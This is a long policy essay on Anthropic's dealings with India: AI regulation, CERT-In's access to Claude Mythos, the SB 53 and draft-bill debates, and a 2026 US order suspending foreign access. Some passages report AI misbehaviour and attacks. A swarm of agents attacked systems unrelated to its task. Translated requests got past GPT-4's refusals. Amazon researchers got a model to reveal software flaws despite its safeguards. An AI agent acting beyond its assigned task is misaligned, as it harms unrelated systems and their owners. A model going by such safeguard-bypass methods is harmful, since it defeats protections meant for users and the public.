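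The government has been stricter about what people see online. Its IT Rules make social media platforms legally responsible if they fail to remove unlawful content such as deepfakes. A change that took effect on 20 February 2026, during the summit, requires labels on realistic AI-generated content and gives platforms three hours to obey a removal order, down from 36. Digital-rights groups objected that three hours leaves no time to check whether an order is justified. This complicates Amodei's argument a bit, since he worried about governments misusing AI and put some trust in India because it is a democracy. A democratic government can also misuse its powers, though voters and courts have a better chance of stopping it.

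By the autumn there were signs of wider regulation. The telecoms regulator proposed that phone and internet companies adopt board-approved AI policies, set up safety committees and report serious AI incidents. The IT ministry (MeitY) was preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation, covering safety and deepfakes. But *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), a Press Trust of India report carried by Free Press Journal, says ministry officials wanted sector regulators to go ahead with their own rules. The officials argued that the risks are much higher in some critical industries, whereas "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

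This is a reasonable way to regulate how a bank or a phone company uses AI. A telecoms regulator knows what happens when a network fails, and it can make an operator test an AI system before letting it reroute calls. But this approach leaves a gap in the area where Amodei proposed to cooperate. No sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model as such, so none has a clear reason to ask whether the next version of Claude could help someone attack a power grid. Unless the ministry's paper leads to new duties for developers, India's access to models for testing will depend on the developers' goodwill. Amodei supports such duties in the United States, but he didn't ask India to impose any.

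### Influence over models built elsewhere

India can influence developers abroad in at least three ways, and its size helps with all of them to some extent.

India's most direct way to influence AI developers is to set conditions for selling there. The European Union has done this with its AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models wherever they are based. The EU has this power because its customers spend far more and it passed a law, not because of its population, which is about a third of India's. Anthropic would lose some revenue if it left India, but probably only a small share of its total. The Indian government could still ask for a lot, since AI companies are competing hard for future customers there, but it has so far chosen not to.

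India is also one of the few countries that get on well enough with the United States, China, Russia and Britain to bring them together. All four were among the roughly 90 countries and international organisations that endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration. The American and British governments had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

However, the declaration required very little of them. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Kratsios, the White House official, said at the same summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Since his government could endorse the declaration that same week, it was not going to constrain American developers much.

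India's most promising contribution to safety testing is its knowledge of languages that developers don't know well. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may agree to it in another language, because its developer has done less safety training in that language. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests much more often by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They had far less success with Hindi and Bengali, which suggests that testers should start with the smaller Indian languages. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still need testing, and an American laboratory may have no one who speaks a language such as Santali.

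This kind of testing needs fluent speakers and patience more than huge computing power. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which discusses testing in general, reports that experts at the summit said new models keep outgrowing the available benchmarks. Brookings considers it more practical to begin by testing how reliably models do what they are already known to do, and India could start there. Anthropic's tests with Karya in farming and law are a first step, though they measure whether Claude is helpful, not whether it is dangerous.

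India's government is realistic about its position. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the government's Economic Survey, describes frontier AI as "highly concentrated" in a small set of firms with access to capital, chips and talent. In this position, India can lead on some questions, such as how AI should work in Indian languages, but will find it hard to lead on whether a particular model is safe to release.

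### The dispute over the summit's results

Critics thought the summit gave companies access to the Indian market for little in return. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, and the companies' leaders shared a stage with the prime minister. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that some policymakers found the event more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. She also notes that the declaration calls for equitable AI but does not address the fact that a few countries and corporations hold the computing power and know-how.

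Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but none of this reached the official outcome. The wording of the declarations supports him. In the essay collection that Singh introduces, Tejas Bharadwaj counts 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's.

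Defenders reply that the earlier summits left out most of the world's concerns. Singh argues that countries need to know how AI can reach poor and remote users, and who controls the resources it depends on. She thinks the summit established these questions as legitimate grounds for cooperation, not "secondary concerns" to take up once safety has been settled. Bharadwaj adds that the working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing resources for the Global South, even though the declaration didn't include safety.

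Carnegie India, which published both essays, isn't a disinterested judge. It was a "knowledge partner" to one of the summit's other working groups and helped build one of its main products, a library of successful AI projects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former president of its parent organisation, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. But Brookings, which had no such role, also found that safety was still being addressed as a practical matter of testing and standards, although it called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". It noted that the declaration describes secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational".

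The defenders are right that development belongs on the agenda. A government with so many farmers to serve has good reason to ask what AI can do for them before it worries about systems that might escape human control. But this doesn't answer Brakel, because the summit could have dealt with both. The distinction between development and safety also looks weaker now, because within about three months Indian officials were checking their banking and government software for flaws that a new Anthropic model might find. If criminals used such a model to shut down UPI payments, the victims would include the street vendors and farmers that the summit wanted AI to serve.

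The computer scientist Stuart Russell took a middle position, telling Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Bharadwaj would like governments to discuss there a global institution, patterned on the European physics laboratory CERN, that could audit models independently. Such an institution would suit India well, since evaluation is expensive and mostly limited to big companies and a few state institutes. But he sees little appetite for a global watchdog among the leading AI countries.

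### CERT-In and access to Mythos

The closest thing to the security cooperation Amodei proposed began with Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic restricted it to trusted organisations because the same skill would help attackers. In April it started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before criminals find them.

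In late May, India was testing some of its most sensitive financial and government applications in response to the threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys and TCS were among the companies doing the testing, and Infosys was looking for ways to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software. By early July, the government was also planning a unified command for threats from the newest AI models, as Aryan (2026) reported in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats*.

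Getting access to the model itself took much longer, and the reports are hard to reconcile. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that Indian government agencies and private firms had secured access through Glasswing. But Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said on 3 July that India was still "talking with American counterparts" about access.

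Both accounts may be right, since a few Indian organisations could have had access while the ministry was still asking on behalf of the rest. KNN India, a business news service, put the number of Indian participants in single digits after an expansion that added about 150 organisations worldwide. It mentioned CERT-In, the national computer security team, only as a possible future user. In June the American government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models for almost three weeks, which may have undone some of what India had gained.

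Krishnan said that India could do 60 to 70 per cent of its security testing with the models it already had. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), an IANS report, turned this into a claim that those models had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. The two statements are very different, because a team might check most of its software with an ordinary model and still miss the rare flaws that only the best one can find.

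CERT-In had access to the model by 3 November, nearly nine months after the keynote. Ministry officials said CERT-In would feed material to it slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". This caution makes sense because, to check a government payment system, CERT-In may have to show the system's code to a model run by a foreign company.

This cooperation is valuable, but Amodei proposed in the keynote that India test models, whereas CERT-In is using a model to test India's software. CERT-In plans to study Mythos's abilities and risks before using it more widely, and may learn things that Anthropic would want to know. But Anthropic had already decided to offer the model to its partners, and nobody has suggested that CERT-In's findings could change that decision.

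Anthropic's work with the National e-Governance Division, which builds online public services, has less to do with safety testing. During the December visit on which he announced the applied AI lab, Cuéllar attended a technology dialogue in Bengaluru that the office of the government's principal scientific adviser helped organise, according to Prokerala. Anthropic listed its Indian projects at the time but mentioned no agreement to test its models and no exchange of jobs data with the government. It would have had good reason to announce either one that day, so probably neither exists yet.

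### Anthropic's agreements with other governments

Anthropic has made agreements with other countries like the one Amodei proposed for India. In August 2024, it agreed to give the American AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Claude before it went on sale. When Anthropic opened its Tokyo office in October 2025, it signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute on evaluation methods. It did not sign a similar agreement when it opened its Bengaluru office four months later.

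| Country | Arrangement | Does it cover safety testing of models? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 agreement with the AI Safety Institute, since renamed | Yes, including before release |
| Britain | Tests by its AI Security Institute, and a 2025 memorandum mainly about public services | Yes |
| Japan | 2025 memorandum with its AI Safety Institute | Yes, on methods of evaluation |
| India | New Delhi commitments | Only performance across languages and cultures |
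| India | Work with CERT-In and the National e-Governance Division | No, the agencies use Claude for their own tasks |

Many of Anthropic's dealings with governments, in India and elsewhere, are about sales. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announces a 40 per cent discount for American public bodies, about 500 of which now use Claude, but doesn't deal with testing. The United States differs from India, though, in also having an institute with specialists who can examine the models.

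This suggests why India has no agreement. Anthropic could sign with the American, British and Japanese institutes, but India's institute is a loose network with little money, and the Indian government had other priorities. Anthropic may also have been in no hurry, since pre-release testing takes time and can delay a product. It has invested heavily in outside evaluation elsewhere. In September, it announced that the consulting company Accenture would provide independent evaluators to work inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Partnerships* page mentions an expected investment of at least $1 billion over five years. An agreement with India's institute would cost a tiny fraction of that, and testers who speak Telugu, Odia and Assamese could find problems that Accenture's evaluators might miss.

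## Amodei's case for regulation and the charge that it protects incumbents

Amodei told Kamath that governments in general should regulate AI developers, though he has not asked India to put legal duties on them. In The Singju Post's transcript, he calls for "proactive" and "sensible" regulation that doesn't slow the technology down. Kamath suspected that such rules would mainly protect companies like Anthropic from new competitors.

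### Why he wants governments to have a say

Kamath asked whether someone who once planned to be a professor was the right person to hold so much influence. Amodei answered that there was "a certain randomness" in who ends up running companies that may soon power much of the economy. He said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable that power was concentrating in this industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". He thinks the technology naturally tends to concentrate power, so he wants elected governments to counter that tendency.

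He also mentioned a check inside Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members have no financial stake in the company and ultimately appoint most of its board. The trust can restrain Amodei but can do little about the power of the AI industry as a whole.

Amodei's worry about concentration is reasonable, but regulation doesn't necessarily make the industry less concentrated. If a law makes five companies publish their safety tests, the public learns more about the companies, but the same five still build the models.

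The argument applies to Indians at least as well as to Americans. India is Claude.ai's second-largest market, yet Indians can't vote for the legislators in Sacramento or Washington who write the rules Anthropic must follow. If people deserve a say over a technology that may run much of their economy, India's government should have one too, though Amodei didn't draw this conclusion.

### From not slowing down to slowing down

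Later in the interview, Amodei compared developing AI to steering a car past trees and potholes. He said developers "might need to occasionally slow down a bit", probably temporarily. This seems to contradict his wish for rules that don't slow the technology.

The two remarks can be consistent if the first is about laws and the second is about companies' voluntary choices. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, which is a common reason for wanting a law. If Amodei thought slowing down might become necessary, he needed either an agreement among developers or a law that would sometimes slow them all.

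At the time, he was mostly asking for transparency. In his January essay, he wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June he went further. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic also published its Advanced AI Framework, which called for compulsory testing and audits and a way to block dangerous releases.

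By September he had given up the limit he described to Kamath. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities". His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He said slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

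This is a fair reason for Amodei to change his mind between 2023 and 2026. It explains less about the seven months after the interview, because he had already told Kamath that models were close to human-level intelligence.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Anthropic is trying a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

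The delay is only 14 days. With a new model every two or three months, Anthropic would lose 16 to 23 per cent of its research time if every release advanced the frontier and the research stopped completely during each delay. The actual loss will be much smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, also thinks Amodei hasn't gone far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China. Amodei now wants the law to impose a slowdown, though one his critics consider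 tiny. He still opposes a pause, because he thinks it isn't feasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### The $500 million exemption

Kamath's objection was about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the established companies it was meant to restrain. For example, a rule that cost every AI developer $2 million a year would barely affect a company with revenue of $15 billion, but it might force a start-up with revenue of $3 million to close. Kamath suggested that if Amodei's warnings led governments to act, it would become "harder for the new people coming in".

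"I don't agree with that at all," Amodei replied. He pointed to SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported. He said it exempted every company with less than $500 million in annual revenue and applied only to Anthropic and "three or four other companies". He added that everything Anthropic had proposed or planned to propose had the same character.

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A developer becomes a "frontier developer" when it uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

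| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
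| Publish, follow and review each year a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

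Amodei was therefore right about the heavier duties but wrong that smaller companies are wholly exempt. The law firm note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) likewise says that all frontier developers must publish reports on new models. However, the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers.

His count of the companies may be slightly low, though the list is still short and includes only very rich companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are the obvious four besides Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba have more than enough revenue and may have trained large enough models.

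Amodei also described SB 53 fairly when he said it makes companies show the safety tests they have run. The law doesn't set a minimum result for those tests. Each large developer writes its own framework and must follow it, and the law gives the state no power to stop a release. These limits make it a weak safety law, but they also make it hard to see how it could keep a newcomer out.

### What SB 53 would mean for Indian developers

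No Indian developer is publicly known to have trained a model large enough to count. Researchers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Sarvam, one of the Indian companies that signed the New Delhi commitments, presented a model with 105 billion parameters at the summit. If Sarvam had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using every parameter for every token, the training would have taken about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of California's threshold. The real figure is probably lower, because developers often design models of this size to use only some of their parameters for each token.

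Crossing the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, more than the IndiaAI Mission's budget for the year. A modern AI chip might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the work would take about 70 million chip-hours, at $2 an hour. An Indian start-up that could afford this would then have to publish a page of basic facts in California and report serious accidents, paperwork that might take a lawyer a few days.

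The affiliate rule, which counts a parent company's revenue towards the $500 million, could matter more in India, where large business groups own companies in many industries. Tata Consultancy Services takes in that much in about six days, so any frontier developer it controlled would face the heavier duties straight away, though the company could easily afford them.

Indian start-ups that build on Claude through its API don't train frontier models, so California's SB 53 puts no duties on them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model also seems to be exempt, because the definition refers to computing power that the developer itself has used. The law is therefore no barrier to the entrepreneurs Kamath had in mind. It may help their customers a little, since a bank in Mumbai, for example, can read the risk summaries it requires American developers to publish.

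The thresholds could change, because California's technology department will review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend updates. The legislators also wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further laws. Kamath's fear makes more sense for those later laws than for SB 53.

### Capture by weak rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made Kamath's charge more bluntly. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that state regulation was damaging start-ups. The thresholds in SB 53 are a good answer to that charge.

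But a large company can also benefit from regulation by keeping it weak. It could help write a law that requires little more than the company already does and prevents anyone else from passing a stricter one. That law would protect the company even with an exemption for every start-up. Kamath didn't ask about this kind of capture, and Amodei's answer about small companies doesn't address it.

SB 53 gives this charge some support. Legislators noted in the law that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators also narrowed the bill in response to opposition, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. So part of the exemption that Amodei cited against the charge of capture resulted from bargaining with the bill's opponents.

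Amodei says that Anthropic wanted a stronger SB 53. In a long reply to a critic on 7 December 2026, which the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 published in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026), he said that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version earlier, but that the authors had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. If this is right, large companies did weaken the bill, but Anthropic didn't ask for that.

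He also said he had studied regulatory capture in 2024, during negotiations over SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks and wrote possible alternatives himself. An investor made what Amodei called a mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that it makes basically no sense as a criticism of AI regulation.

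### The draft federal bill

The best evidence for capture by weak rules is a confidential draft bill on AI safety that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

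These numbers match those in SB 53, but the draft applies them differently. In California, a material risk is enough to require a large developer to assess the danger and publish a summary. The draft would let the government act only if the risk were imminent. If a model could help a small group design a dangerous virus over six months, a judge might well doubt that the danger was imminent until it was too late to recall the model.

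Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test developers and their models periodically. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that developers could pay these evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of the kinds listed, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it, and the department could then ask a court to block the model. This goes well beyond SB 53, which gives no one the power to block a model.

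However, the draft would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei says Anthropic had put a lot of resources into fighting earlier federal attempts to do that. Members of Congress already had a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that it reads like business interests winning out over safety. The government had already shown that it could act with little justification. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that the government's June order suspending foreign access to two Anthropic models cited only undefined security concerns. That order gave Anthropic both a commercial reason and a fair one to want a court involved.

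The journalist Brian Merchant, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), accused Anthropic of "trying to write its own laws". The governance adviser Mark Neely, in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), gave Anthropic credit for a test that a court could enforce, but warned that regulated companies tend to "set the bar where the proposer can clear it". This is the most convincing form of the charge of regulatory capture, because people who have spent years inside a company may honestly believe that the rules it can meet are the sensible ones.

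Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies", using the same adjective Amodei had used with Kamath. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a circulated draft still works as a template, so a weak one is a bad place to start. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety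 bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company then conceded its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In December Amodei took responsibility for Anthropic packaging the text to look like a complete bill and for making the part on state laws too broad. He said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. He also said he hadn't read the draft, because it wasn't a major effort to pass a law. This makes deliberate regulatory capture less likely, but it isn't very reassuring from someone who had worked through SB 1047 himself two years earlier.

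He still defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never develop a rigorous procedure and could end up approving too many, while one that has to justify itself to a judge has to be careful. His argument has some merit, but he left out the burden of proof. The American drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, and critics complain more often that the regulator is slow than that it is lax. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous.

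### Whether Anthropic stood alone, and what it cost

Amodei exaggerated when he told Kamath that Anthropic had called for regulation while "all the other companies and the administration" had said there shouldn't be any. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. In 2024 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, publicly supported SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it only cautious support. In Amodei's own account of SB 53, another large company had agreed to stay neutral.

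The claim was closer to the truth in 2025, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the other big developers did anything similar and the administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic's position is now more widely shared. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, and Amodei writes that a White House accord recommended steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators.

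He also told Kamath that "regulation of AI holds us back commercially" and that warning people about one's own product is not an effective marketing strategy. He said Anthropic's position on chip policy had made some of its suppliers very angry. In December he said that parts of the government had been hostile to the company, partly because of its work on state laws.

Some of Anthropic's trouble with the government had causes other than its support for regulation. According to *What's Happening Now*, the company ended up on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Holding to that principle harmed Anthropic, but the principle was about how customers may use Claude, so the dispute is little evidence of how much supporting regulation has hurt the company. The relationship also wasn't entirely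 hostile. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports from June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency.

Amodei's November essay also weakens his claim about marketing. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that these sometimes attract customers too. Skilled researchers are among an AI company's scarcest resources, so a reputation for caution that helps recruit them is worth a lot of money.

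Anthropic has not suffered much overall. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, raising $81.34 billion, according to Webindia123's *Dario Amodei says Anthropic will not bend to business, political pressure* (2026). It might have grown faster if it had kept quiet about regulation, but nobody can check that. SB 53 probably cost it very little, since it was already publishing a safety framework.

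### "Judge us by our actions"

Kamath twice questioned whether Amodei's modesty was sincere. He first asked whether "this projection of humility" was simply something a company with shareholders has to do. Later he said people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and suggested that Amodei might be more convincing if he admitted to wanting a profit. Amodei disagreed, listed several of Anthropic's decisions, and said, "I just ask you to judge us by our actions."

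Kamath then compared him to rich people who call capitalism bad but keep accumulating wealth. Amodei answered that he didn't think AI was bad, only that it needed steering. He could have given a better answer by mentioning the pledge he and Anthropic's six other founders had made to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He had written about it in January, as Angelo (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. The pledge applies only to the founders' wealth, though, and doesn't change the company's power.

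Amodei had told Kamath that Anthropic tries not to make too many promises and to keep the ones it makes. His test became awkward for the company in the same week that the interview came out, when Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from 2023 to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training. The new policy commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but *What's Happening Now* describes it as leaving Anthropic "significantly less constrained than before".

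Kaplan's reasoning is a decent argument for regulation. If no company can stop alone without falling behind, only a rule that applies to all of them will make any of them stop. But his reasoning gives little reason to trust Anthropic's voluntary promises, because the company gave this one up when competition made it hard to keep.

Anthropic's political spending fits Amodei's case better. On 12 February, four days before he opened the Bengaluru office, the company announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was meant to counter Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws and had raised more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. A company that wanted only weak rules would have had little reason to make such a gift. But the sum equalled only about half a day of Anthropic's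 revenue at the rate Kamath mentioned.

Amodei says Anthropic has also worked for tougher state laws. In his December reply, he said that SB 53 had made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic had played a key part in passing the country's strongest AI law, in Illinois. Anthropic has also begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which no law required.

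These efforts did not satisfy the people who signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They complained mainly that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise the company had dropped in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

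Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. In remarks the company released afterwards, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could keep control of them. He promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would change this. In his essay at the end of the month, he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

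These promises closely resemble the one Anthropic abandoned in February, but they are harder to check. The old policy set out levels of capability and the safety measures each one required, so an outsider could at least ask whether the company had met them. Amodei hasn't said what evidence would persuade him to stop, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who would lose money if he stopped.

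## India's dependence on American models

American officials can decide whether Indians can use Claude. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two strongest models, and nobody in India could use the one on general release again until 1 July. Less than four months before the order, Amodei had told Kamath that Anthropic wanted to work with Indian companies and not just sell to Indian consumers.

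The episode made AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and govern AI without depending on another state's permission, an urgent subject in India. People use the term for at least four things. For a hospital in Chennai that uses an AI model to summarise patients' records, sovereignty could mean that the hospital stores the records in India, that the model runs on a computer in India, that an Indian company owns the model, or that the hospital knows nobody abroad can switch the model off. Many arrangements meet the first two conditions but leave a foreign company, and its government, able to end the service.

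### What Amodei said about data and servers

Amodei told Kamath that he expected demand for data centres around the world and that Anthropic was "very supportive of that", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He also expected countries to pass laws that keep customers' personal data inside their borders, as he said Europe had done. He gave this as one reason to "keep the inference running locally in those countries".

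Amodei overstated the European rules a little. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker protection, but it doesn't generally require companies to keep the data in the EU. India is stricter in some areas. Since 2018 its central bank has required companies to store payment data only in India, so an Indian payments company has a practical need for what he described.

Anthropic now offers local inference in India, which helps with rules like these but gives customers only limited control, even over their data. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

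Amodei didn't discuss who could cut off access, and Kamath didn't ask. At the time the question probably seemed remote, because the American government had never treated the use of an AI model as an export.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and stayed restricted to trusted organisations. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, when it was nearly three the next morning in India.

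The letter required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the requirement covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, and every organisation incorporated outside the United States. An Indian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco lost access, as did engineers in Hyderabad and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

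The order still allowed Americans in the United States to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company withdrew both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify flaws in software despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did very little to keep the technique from foreigners.

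On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, it dropped the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is a small but lasting drawback for India, where so much of Claude's use is technical.

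### What Indian users lost

Most Indian users lost fairly little. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available.

But the order came at an awkward time for TCS, which a day earlier had announced a partnership to provide Claude to 50,000 employees and build products with it for banks and other regulated industries. Business Today's *Indian IT's AI partnerships face first sovereignty scare* (2026) noted that Infosys and HCLTech had also announced partnerships with American AI developers. TCS could keep using the older models, but a cautious bank would now want to know what would happen if the model behind its new system suddenly became unavailable.

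Companies that wanted to use Mythos to protect their systems had more at stake. The payments companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which runs Paytm, had been asking Anthropic for access to an earlier version since April, as Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

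The same order could have done much more damage six months after the release, once Indian firms had rebuilt their work around Fable. It would also have hurt them more if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because American software firms would then have kept the model while their Indian competitors lost it.

### The American assurance

India raised its concerns in Washington during a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said on 25 June that American officials had told his delegation that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*).

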